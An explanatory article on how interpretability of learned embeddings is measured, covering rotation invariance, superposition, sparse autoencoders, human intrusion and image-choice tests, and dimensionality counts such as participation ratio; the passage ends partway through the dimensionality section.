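# Measuring how interpretable a learned embedding is: dimensionality, sparsity and clusterability as proxies

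## What makes an embedding interpretable, and why indirect scores are used

An embedding is a table of numbers that a model learns in order to represent a set of items, such as words, images or documents. Each item has one row of the table, its vector, and each column is a dimension, one coordinate axis of the space in which the items lie. Items with similar rows tend to be similar in meaning or use, which is why search engines, text classifiers and language models depend on such tables. An embedding is interpretable to the extent that people can tell what its numbers stand for. Testing that on people is slow and expensive, so researchers often fall back on properties that a computer can calculate: how few dimensions the embedding uses, how few features are active for each item, and how well the items fall into groups. (A feature is any learned quantity that can be active or inactive for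 an item; a single dimension is the simplest case.)

### Three ways to read the table

Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, ran the GloVe algorithm on all of English Wikipedia and got a table of 50,000 words by 300 dimensions. GloVe works from counts of which words occur near each other, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar rows. To compare two words, a program takes the dot product of their rows by multiplying the entries pairwise and adding up the results. Often it also divides by the lengths of the two vectors, which gives the cosine similarity. Either way, the result is a single number that is fairly hard to interpret. As Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, a high value can reflect shared meaning, looser relatedness, or little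 more than overlapping wording.

Six words and three dimensions are enough to show most of the difficulties. Call this table embedding A.

| Word | Dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| car | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| bus | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| apple | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| pear | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

The obvious way to read A is one column at a time, by looking at which words have large values and asking what they share. These words are animals in column 1, vehicles in column 2 and fruit in column 3. Much of the literature assumes this reading. *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding* (Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot, 2024) gives the common definition of an interpretable embedding as one whose dimensions people can make sense of. *Position* (2025), a paper on discovery with sparse autoencoders, has a stricter definition for a single feature,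 whose values should track the presence or absence of one concept. A concept here is a category or property that people recognise, such as "animal".

Interpreting an axis takes more care in a real table than in A. Şenel and colleagues found a column of their GloVe table in which words for jobs average 0.38, but this is not a strong response to jobs, because the entire vocabulary averages 0.37 there. In another column, the job words average 0.44 and the vocabulary averages −0.05, a difference that probably is meaningful. In a third column, words to do with cars have nearly the same average as the vocabulary (−0.08 against −0.04) but vary much less, with a standard deviation of 0.15 against 0.35. A list of the column's largest entries would miss this difference in spread.

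A person can also interpret a direction that is a weighted mixture of columns rather than a single axis. A famous example is word arithmetic, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near "queen". This can work even if no single column represents gender. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) describes the same effect in an image-processing network. Subtracting the representation of a ball from that of a pink ball leaves approximately a "pink" direction, and adding this direction to the representation of an elephant gives approximately that of a pink elephant.

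The reader can instead ignore the columns and look at which items lie close together. In A, cat is clearly paired with dog, car with bus, and apple with pear. However, Şenel and colleagues warn that some clusters in an embedding will match no category that people would expect. People can also group words by almost any property, such as colour (sun, lemon and honey) or slowness (snail, tractor and tortoise).

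### Why dense embeddings resist reading

Most entries in A are zero. GloVe and similar methods produce dense tables, in which nearly every entry is nonzero. The columns of these tables rarely have a clear meaning, partly because training doesn't fix the directions of the axes.

Embedding B shows this. It is A multiplied by the 3 × 3 matrix with −1/3 on the diagonal and 2/3 everywhere else, which rotates A by 180° about the line through the origin and (1, 1, 1). Cat moves to (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), car to (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and apple to (2/3, 2/3, −1/3). The vectors for dog, bus and pear are 0.8 times those for cat, car and apple, respectively. The rotation preserves every distance, so the groups are unchanged. In both embeddings, cat and dog are 0.2 apart, and cat and car are about 1.41 apart.

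The columns, however, have changed completely. The largest values in B's first column belong to car and apple, followed by bus and pear, and nobody would name that column "animal". With only three categories, someone who also looked at the bottom of the column would notice that only the animals are negative, but this soon stops working when hundreds of categories are mixed into each column. The animal concept is still there as a direction. The dot product of each row of B with (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) is 1 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0 for everything else, which is A's first column again. B is therefore unreadable by axis, but it can be read by direction if one knows which direction to use, and its groups are as readable as A's.

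Real embeddings are more like B than A, and Zobnin (2017) explains why in *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*. Many training methods learn one table for words and another for the contexts in which they occur, and the training objective depends only on the dot products between the two. Multiplying the word table by any invertible matrix and undoing the change in the context table leaves the objective the same, so there are infinitely many equally good solutions. Orthogonal transformations, which are rotations and reflections, also preserve the cosine between any two words, so they don't affect measurements of similarity. Zobnin shows that if two training runs agree on the similarities, then under mild conditions their tables differ by approximately an orthogonal transformation. *Word Embeddings* (2020) describes the space as randomly oriented after each run. *Optimal Allocation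 of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves a similar invariance for prediction models that learn embeddings, and recommends interpreting structural relationships instead of coordinate values.

One response is to choose a better rotation. Zobnin trained two models on the Russian Wikipedia and rotated each to its principal axes, the directions along which the word vectors have most of their weight. The leading axes then matched between the two runs much better than the original ones had. In various Russian models, they corresponded to surnames, foreign words and fairy-tale characters, among other things. To score an axis, Zobnin multiplies the two values on that axis for each pair of words by the words' similarity, then sums over all pairs, so an axis scores well if similar words have similar values on it. But the total over all axes is the same for every rotation,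 so making some axes more interpretable by this measure makes others less so. The measure would not separate A and B even axis by axis, because A's three axes carry equal weight, so it seems to me to overrate B.

If rotation were the only problem, the right set of axes would solve it. Superposition makes the problem worse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use this term in *Toy Models of Superposition* for a representation that holds more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was active. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

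Packing features this way makes them interfere with each other. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 along each of its two neighbours. If features are seldom active together, a network can tolerate or filter out most of this noise. Larger spaces can fit many more features with little interference, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Once there are more features than axes, no rotation can give every feature its own axis.

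A feature that responds to several unrelated concepts is polysemantic. Superposition is one explanation for why so many neurons are polysemantic. In the small language model that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied in *Towards Monosemanticity*, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons differ from the columns of a word embedding because a network usually applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Elhage and colleagues argue that this makes the neuron axes special and makes features more likely to line up with them. A word embedding has no such function, so they see no point in analysing its axes.

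### Sparse autoencoders

If the readable features are directions, and there are more of them than dimensions, then someone has to find them. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a dense vector as a combination of a few active features drawn from a large set. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the standard version, which fits in three lines:

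- Encoder: h = ReLU(Ex + b)
- Decoder: x̂ = Dh + c
- Loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The encoder multiplies a dense vector x by a learned matrix E, adds a learned offset b, and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative entry with zero. The result, h, has one entry per feature and usually many more entries than x. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the decoder approximates x by adding up these directions, weighted by the entries of h, plus an offset c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce the loss, which is the squared error of this reconstruction x̂ plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in h. The second term drives most of those entries to zero, and a larger λ strengthens this effect. The columns of D have a fixed length because otherwise the network could reduce the second term by shrinking h and lengthening the columns to match, which would leave the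 reconstruction unchanged.

Suppose E and D are both the matrix that produced embedding B, and the offsets are zero. The encoder then turns B's row for cat, (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), into (1, 0, 0), and the decoder turns it back without error. The same happens for the other five words, so the encoder turns B into A. No other exact reconstruction from directions of length 1 can have a smaller sparsity term. The penalty on h can therefore favor one rotation over another even though distances are the same in both, because the sum of the entries' sizes depends on where the axes point.

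Real SAEs are far larger. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into between 512 and 131,072 features, training on 8 billion data points. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) builds document embeddings from an SAE with 65,536 features. A language model labels each feature after seeing ten phrases that activate it and ten that do not. A user can then keep only the features whose labels concern, say, tone, and cluster the documents on those. This connects two of the readings, because legible axes let people choose which property the documents are grouped by.

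There is decent evidence that SAE features are easier to interpret than the axes they replace. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart et al., 2023) compared SAE features with the original axes, random directions and two classical decompositions, and the SAE features scored highest overall. Their advantage shrank in later layers and nearly vanished in the last. However, a language model produced these scores by describing each feature and then predicting from the description where the feature would be active, so the scores didn't test whether people could understand the features.

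### What the loss leaves out

Embedding C reassigns the six vectors of A so that unrelated words share an axis. In C, cat is (1, 0, 0), bus (0.8, 0, 0), car (0, 1, 0), pear (0, 0.8, 0), apple (0, 0, 1) and dog (0, 0, 0.8). C contains the same points as A, but it is uninterpretable. Its first axis represents cat and bus, and its groups are meaningless even though they are as tight as those in A. No other direction helps, because any direction that gives cat a high value gives bus 0.8 times that value.

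An SAE can reconstruct C exactly as well as B with the same sparsity term, and its loss contains nothing about cats or buses. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) note that this objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which does not ensure that the SAE recovers the intended structure. They also distinguish features that people can describe accurately from features that the original model uses in its computation. People can describe a feature very well even if the model does not use it.

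Something close to C occurs in practice. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a small calculation. Suppose four situations are equally common, each is followed by a different word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to only one situation, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it responds to two situations, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two situations, because its loss is lower.

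### Evaluation with people and evaluation by proxy

A natural way to assess interpretability is to ask people. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and sorts evaluation methods by whether they involve people and real tasks. In application-grounded evaluation, users do their actual work with the system, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simpler task, such as the intrusion test, in which a judge picks out the item that does not belong with the others. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal quantity, called a proxy, in place of their understanding.

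Proxies dominate because direct evaluation is often impractical. According to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), language researchers rarely carry out application-grounded evaluation because it takes so long and suits only one application. Even the simpler intrusion test needs human judges for every dimension, which is tedious for 300 dimensions and infeasible for 65,536, especially in a benchmark like SAEBench that compares more than 200 SAEs. Unlike human judgments, a formula can also be put directly into a training objective, as the sparsity term is. Researchers also can't check the results against a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those are.

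Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or penalty being used, a condition that later work has often overlooked. A paper that shows its method is sparser than a rival therefore assumes that someone has shown that sparsity helps. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allow proxies when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical, but they list the choice of proxy as an open problem. They doubt that even sparsity gives a common measure, because it is hard to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples when one example can hold much more information than one feature.

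### What a valid proxy would have to do

Some of the requirements apply to any measuring instrument. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, lists five for scores of sparse autoencoder (SAE) quality. A score should rise with true quality where that is known, improve as training proceeds, and stay the same when the measurement is repeated with a different random seed. Differences between SAEs should be larger than the score's random variation, and their ranking should not change with settings that are supposed not to matter. Two of the six scores Chanin audited got worse, at some settings, the longer an SAE trained. Chanin adds that a score can be stable and distinguish between SAEs but still measure the wrong thing.

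A proxy for human understanding has to keep tracking it even when designers optimise for the proxy. Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case in which sparsity fails to do this. An SAE with unlimited features could give each item its own feature, so that exactly one is active at a time and the reconstruction is perfect. The six words would then have a cat feature, a dog feature, and so on up to pear. This representation would be as sparse as possible and each feature would be easy to name, but it would only repeat the list of words and no longer show that cats and dogs have anything in common.

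The three small embeddings give a more specific test. A proxy for how readable the axes are should rate A above B, while a proxy for how readable the groups are should rate them the same, because rotation doesn't change the groups. Both proxies should rate C well below A, but no formula that uses only the numbers can do this, because A and C consist of the same six vectors and differ only in which word goes with which vector. Such a formula can measure whether an embedding has the kind of shape that readable embeddings tend to have. Testing whether the shape means anything also requires the words and some record of how people understand them. Şenel and colleagues similarly objected to earlier rotation-based scores because scores calculated directly from the embedding need not reflect human interpretation. Their own method compares each dimension with a collection of more than 6,500 words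 in 110 categories, which they adapted from educational word lists.

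## How people's understanding of a feature is tested

A person can tell embedding A from embedding C in seconds by reading the words. The person sees the two words with the largest values in A's first column, cat and dog, along with a word that is low in that column and high in another, such as apple, and picks the one that does not belong. The same procedure gives cat, bus and apple for C's first column and car, apple and cat for B's, and neither set has a clear odd one out. The procedure therefore ranks A above both B and C, as a measure of readable columns should.

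This is a small example of an intrusion test, which researchers have used since 2009. They have also added other tests for images. A score on any of these tests means little unless we know how well a judge could do without understanding the feature, which has proved harder to establish than it seems.

### Word intrusion

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) developed the test for topic models in *Reading Tea Leaves*. These models describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a probability distribution over words. A topic therefore ranks the whole vocabulary, much as a column of an embedding does. Earlier papers had mostly printed a few topics and let readers decide whether they made sense.

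Each judge sees six words in random order and picks the one that does not belong. Five are the topic's most probable words. The sixth, the intruder, is drawn at random from words that are improbable in this topic, so that it is unlikely to fit the theme by accident, but probable in some other topic, so that judges don't reject it merely because it is rare. A topic's score, called model precision, is the share of judges who choose the intruder. The expected score from guessing is one in six, or about 17%.

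When the words are dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people readily pick apple. When they are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, which share no theme, people choose more or less at random. One real topic from the study falls between these cases, with the top five words committee, legislation, proposal, republican and taxis. Seven of the eight judges took taxis for the intruder, so the topic scored at most one in eight, less than a random list would get on average, even though its other four words plainly belong together. A score below chance can therefore mean that people saw the theme but thought one of the model's words didn't fit it.

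Chang and colleagues applied the test to three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, trained on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and on 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They also measured how well each model predicted the words of documents held back from training, a standard way to compare topic models. The correlated topic model, which accounts for topics that tend to occur together, generally predicted best, but its topics did worst with the human judges. Across the models, intrusion scores tended to fall as predictive likelihood rose, so likelihood was a poor guide for choosing a model with readable topics.

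The test itself may account for part of this result. The intruder comes from another topic, which in the correlated model may be closely related to the one being tested, so judges may have faced harder questions. Scores were also lower for topics whose words have many dictionary senses (a rank correlation of −0.235). The researchers removed proper nouns from the vocabulary because early trials required too much general knowledge.

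A companion task, topic intrusion, tests the rows of the table instead of the columns. The judge reads the title and first few sentences of a document and sees four topics, each represented by its eight most probable words. Three are the topics with the most weight in that document, and the fourth, the intruder, has little weight. A judge guessing at random would find the intruder a quarter of the time. The score is the average of log(weight of the intruder ÷ weight of the topic chosen), which is 0 if every judge finds the intruder and becomes more negative as judges wrongly choose topics with more weight in the document. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored high, while the article "Book", which covers history, science and commerce, scored low.

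### Intrusion questions for embeddings

To test an embedding, a program sorts the words by their values in one column. *SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) showed each judge the top four words and one intruder, a word from the bottom half of that column and the top tenth of at least one other. A judge guessing among the five words would be right 20% of the time. Three crowd workers answered each question, and the majority's choice counted as the answer. If all three disagreed, the researchers picked one of their choices at random.

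Templeton (2020), in *Word Equations*, prints a real question of nearly the same kind, in which the intruder only has to come from the bottom half of the column:

beetle, insect, devote, bee, ants

To build one question, the program picked a dimension at random and took the four words with the highest values in it, which were "beetle", "insect", "bee" and "ants". It then drew "devote" from the bottom half and shuffled the five. Judges knew only that four of the words were similar in some way, and had to pick out the other one, "devote". Templeton had built each dimension from the vector of an existing word, and some judges saw that word, here "ant", as a hint. Hints raised accuracy from 80% to 84%.

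A correct answer here is weak evidence of understanding. "Devote" is the only verb, so a judge could choose it without noticing that the other words name insects. A judge who thought the column was about garden pests or small animals would also choose it, so the test does not show which concept the column represents. The test also covers only the very top of a column with thousands of entries, so a polysemantic dimension would pass easily if its four highest words all came from one of its concepts. Templeton acknowledges that the test gives an incomplete view and does not measure interpretability where it would be most useful, in building classifiers on top of the embedding.

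Percentages from different studies are hard to compare because the studies differ in the number of words they use and in how they combine judges' answers. Suppose each judge finds the intruder 60% of the time, independently of the others, and errors are spread evenly over the other four words. The method of Chang and colleagues would give 60%. A majority vote among three judges, with ties broken at random, would give 72%, because voting cancels some individual errors.

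Subramanian and colleagues found that ordinary GloVe dimensions scored 23% and those of word2vec, another standard method, 26%, while their own sparse versions of the same tables scored far higher. With 300 questions per table, 23% is within sampling error of guessing, but the judges were not choosing at random. Three people picking blindly among five words would all agree 4% of the time, whereas all three judges agreed on 22% of the GloVe questions. At least two agreed on 76% of the questions, but the final answer was the intruder on only 23%, so a majority must have chosen some other word on more than half. Presumably these words stood out for reasons unrelated to the dimension, such as being unfamiliar or a different part of speech. When a question has no theme, people fall back on other cues, which could sometimes lead them to the right answer.

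### Forced choice between images

Units in image networks have no ranked word list, so the judge has to work from pictures. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, designed a test for convolutional networks, which slide many small filters across an image. A program can average a filter's response over each photograph in a large collection and sort the photographs by that average, as it sorts words by their values in one column of an embedding.

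In the fullest version of the test, nine photographs that strongly activate the unit appear on one side of the screen and nine that activate it least appear on the other. Two new photographs, one from each end of the activation ranking, appear in the middle. The judge picks the new photograph they think also activates the unit strongly, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing. They rate their confidence on a three-point scale and then learn the right answer.

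Ten people who knew convolutional networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units of the network GoogLeNet. They answered correctly 92% of the time with reference photographs and 82% of the time with synthetic images instead. An optimisation procedure had generated the synthetic images to activate the unit as strongly as possible, and many researchers used such images to explain what units respond to. Without any reference images, people did little better than chance, so they could not reliably work out the answer from the two photographs in the middle alone. In a second experiment, with 23 people, experts did no better than novices.

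Accuracy depends a good deal on what participants see. It was 73% when they saw one strongly activating photograph as a reference, and 91% when they saw nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating ones. Three participants stressed that the weakly activating images had helped them a lot. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised when participants found the right answer, and could not explain how the participants had done it. They designed the task to get the best possible performance and present the results as something like an upper bound.

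*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used this test to compare nine networks. Larger networks might be easier to interpret, because they have more units and so less need to pack several features into each. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. The researchers chose 84 units from each network, drawing a layer at random and then a unit within it, so that the wide later layers would not dominate the sample. Thirty people judged each unit. Each participant had to pass practice questions, then answered 40 real questions mixed with five obvious ones to check attention. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

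With photographs as references, all nine networks scored around 80%, and most of the differences between them were not statistically significant. Neither network size nor the amount of training data made units easier to interpret. The newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), did somewhat worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The networks' image-classification accuracy varied far more, from about 60% to 85%, and did not predict their interpretability scores with photographs.

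Zimmermann and colleagues show that a score of 80% depends on testing people with extreme images. For two of the networks, they kept the reference images but took the two query images from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very end. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as references, and nearly to chance with synthetic ones. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that were easiest at the extremes did not reliably stay easy. The activations formed a single smooth distribution without separate peaks, which counts against the possible objection that the test was unfair because the milder images reflected a different kind of behaviour from the references. People had learned what the images that activate a unit most strongly look like, but this told them little about its response to most other images.

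The study also tested only individual units. If a network represents a concept as a direction across many units (see the last section), judging units one at a time will miss it. The researchers estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would require over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

### How well people do without the evidence

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, suspected that people could pass the forced-choice test by elimination. In their example, the weakly activating reference images all show corn, and so does one of the two query images. A judge can infer that the other query image is the answer without knowing what the unit responds to.

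They tested this on two of the nine networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 of 50,000), which reveal almost nothing about the unit. If the test measured only whether people understand what activates a unit, accuracy should have dropped to 50%. It was 60.0% on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials with 62 people) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials with 46 people), both significantly above chance. The earlier condition without reference images could not have shown this, because it removed the weakly activating images too.

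The floor is therefore higher than 50%, and it differs between networks. Zimmermann and colleagues had scored ResNet-50 at 83% and ViT-B/32 at 80%. Colin and colleagues calculate that ResNet-50 is 23 points above its own floor and ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its own, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

Whether the reversal holds depends on how one corrects for the floor. Subtraction ignores that a network with a higher floor has less room to improve. The usual correction for guessing divides the gain by the room available, which gives 23/40 for ResNet-50 and about 27/46 for ViT-B/32. Both are roughly 58%, so the two networks tie. The control does show that a three-point gap between two networks in this test cannot be read as a difference in interpretability. It also weakens the finding about scale, because if floors can differ by six points between networks, similar scores could have hidden real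 differences of that size. This doubt does not apply to the collapse on less extreme images, which compares each network with itself.

Elimination is less of a concern in word intrusion, because the judge sees no list of words that score low on the dimension. But the agreement among judges on the GloVe questions suggests that the floor for this test also depends on the words. A comparable control would replace the dimension's four top words with words from the middle of the column and measure how often people still found the intruder.

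### Localizability and semanticity

Colin and colleagues propose replacing forced choice with two tests that give the judge no wrong option to eliminate. In one, the judge points to where a feature is active in a new image, and in the other, writes down what the feature is.

They also had people judge the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on the last layer of each network, instead of single neurons. To compare networks fairly, they chose one image from each of 559 broad classes and, for every network, took the three features that mattered most to its classification of each image. This gives 1,677 trials per network and between 545 and 1,305 distinct features, since the same feature can matter for several images. A pilot study had shown that judging many features once gives a steadier average for a network than judging a few features repeatedly. With this design, most individual features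 get only a few clicks, so the scores are more informative about whole networks than about any one feature. The sample also consists of features that influence the network's decisions, which may not resemble its features in general.

In both tests, the judge first studies one synthetic image that activates the feature, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and a heatmap for each photograph showing where the feature is active. In the localizability test, the judge then clicks on the spot in a new photograph where they expect the feature to appear. A program compares the click with that photograph's own heatmap, which the judge does not see. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels whose value is no higher than the value at the click, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score s is then:

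- if p is less than m: s = 0.5 × p/m
- otherwise: s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m)

A click on the hottest pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of exactly average heat scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues call this scale chance-anchored. The score also depends on m, the share of pixels that are below average heat. If a feature is concentrated in a small area and m is 0.9, a click on a pixel hotter than 95% of the image scores 0.75. For a diffuse feature with an m of 0.5, the same click scores 0.95. The adjustment is needed because a click hotter than 95% of the pixels is less impressive when 90% of them are nearly cold.

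Despite its name, the 0.5 anchor is not the average score of someone who clicks at random, even though their clicks hit average heat on average. For such a person, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the average score is 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.5 for the diffuse feature and only 0.3 for the concentrated one. Real people who don't understand a feature will probably click on the main object, which could raise their score again. Finding the true floor would require the same kind of control that Colin and colleagues ran on the forced-choice test.

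The heatmaps are estimates of where a feature is active. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from another method, every network's score fell by 6 to 14 points. The networks' ranking stayed broadly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.71, which is not statistically significant for six networks.

In the semanticity test, the judge writes a short description of the feature and rates their confidence in it from 1 to 5. There is no correct description to compare it with, so the test uses two other measures, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility measures whether the description fits the images. A program cuts a small square around the spot where the feature is most active in each of the nine photographs, and CLIP, a model that embeds images and text in the same space, computes the average cosine similarity between the squares and the description. Using squares instead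 of full images can give more precise descriptions a higher score. For one feature, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored the same on full images, but the longer description scored higher on the squares. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature score 0.19 on average. Agreement measures whether different people describe the same feature in similar terms, using cosine similarity between embeddings of their sentences. It can be high even if everyone makes the same mistake, such as naming the most obvious object in the photographs.

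About 440 people took part. The analysis covers the 377 who passed the quality checks and their roughly 13,400 responses, each either a click or a description with a confidence rating. The six networks were all vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled images. The other four, all about the size of ViT-B, are foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that can be adapted to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images paired with text. The table gives the median scores, with localizability multiplied by 100.

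| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B beats all four foundation models on localizability, plausibility and agreement. This also holds with the other heatmaps and with six other models in place of CLIP to score the descriptions. The smaller ViT-S, however, barely beats CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability, and it falls below both with the other heatmaps.

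CLIP's plausibility ranking is somewhat suspect because CLIP is both one of the models being compared and the model that scores them. It ranks third by its own scores, but fifth when a different model, BLIP, scores the same descriptions. The researchers acknowledge that any external scorer has its own biases, and they see no way yet to check a free-form description directly against the network's feature.

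The two tests largely agree on which networks are more interpretable, with correlations of 0.84 between localizability and plausibility and 0.82 between localizability and agreement. This is encouraging because pointing and writing are very different tasks, but the correlations are based on only six networks. Individual features can still be easy to locate but hard to name, or easy to name but hard to locate.

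People's confidence was a poor guide to how well they had done, correlating only weakly with plausibility (0.34) and agreement (0.30). Judges were more confident about DINOv2's features than about any other network's, yet DINOv2 came last on localizability and agreement and second to last on plausibility. Other researchers had treated its features as a reference for interpretable representations. A researcher who looks through a few features and finds that they seem to make sense is relying on the same kind of impression.

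## Dimensionality: how many dimensions there are to understand

Judges in most of these tests look at one feature at a time, so an embedding with more features takes more work to understand. This makes dimensionality an obvious proxy for interpretability. If two embeddings perform equally well and one has 50 columns while the other has 300, a person can review the smaller one in a sixth of the time. But there are at least four ways to count the dimensions of the same embedding, and the results can differ by a factor of ten or more.

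### Four ways to count

The simplest measure of dimensionality is the number of columns in the embedding table. The designer usually fixes this number before training, so it is only an upper limit on how many dimensions the trained embedding uses. For example, a table with 300 columns may vary along only 20 directions.

The participation ratio counts the directions along which the items actually vary. To calculate it, a program subtracts each column's mean and computes the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of columns varies together. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, are the variances along the table's principal axes. The participation ratio is the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares:

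PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If D of the eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is exactly D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe it as a soft version of the matrix's rank, the number of nonzero eigenvalues. An extra eigenvalue close to zero raises the rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio. They also cite earlier work in which a table with a participation ratio of, say, 20 typically had 70–80% of its variance along its 20 leading axes, with the other 20–30% along the remaining axes.

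Researchers use the name "effective rank" for several soft counts of this kind. A common definition starts from each eigenvalue's share of the total variance, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σ λⱼ, and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective rank also equals D when there are D equal eigenvalues. Some versions use the square roots of the eigenvalues, which makes the count higher. The two measures differ substantially when many weak directions accompany a few strong ones. Suppose one axis has half the variance and 100 others share the rest equally. The participation ratio is about 4, but the effective rank is 20. A concept that applies to few items contributes little variance, so the participation ratio can miss many such concepts.

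Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate an item on the surface where the items lie, even if that surface bends through many columns. Points spread evenly around a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and a participation ratio of 2. The TwoNN method, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced, estimates intrinsic dimension from each item's distances to its nearest neighbour (r₁) and its second nearest (r₂). The volume within a distance r of a point grows as r to the power d, where d is the intrinsic dimension. If the density of items is roughly constant near each point, it follows that

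share of items with r₂/r₁ greater than μ = μ⁻ᵈ

On a line, half of the items have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. On a plane a quarter do, and in ten dimensions about one in a thousand do. The method calculates the ratio of these two distances for every item and finds the number of dimensions, d, that best fits the observed shares. It leaves out the largest 10% of ratios because they make the fit unstable. For 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, it gave 2.01.

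A readable table and an unreadable one can have the same value on every one of these counts. Each column of embedding A has a mean of 0.3. The covariance matrix has 0.183 on the diagonal and −0.09 everywhere else, and its eigenvalues are 0.273, 0.273 and 0.003. The participation ratio is therefore 0.55² / 0.149, or about 2.02. Without centring, it would be exactly 3. The third eigenvalue is tiny because each word's entries add up to 1 or 0.8, so the six points lie almost in a plane. Embedding B is a rotation of A, which leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, and C contains the same six points as A. All three therefore have a participation ratio of 2.02, an effective rank of 2.07 and three columns. Six words are too few for TwoNN, but it uses only distances, which are also the same in all three. Dimensionality can therefore show, at most, how much there is to read in a table whose axes someone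 has already found readable.

The counts are also harder to measure than the formulas suggest. Chun and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the participation ratio measured on P items and Q sampled columns follows

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/PR(true)

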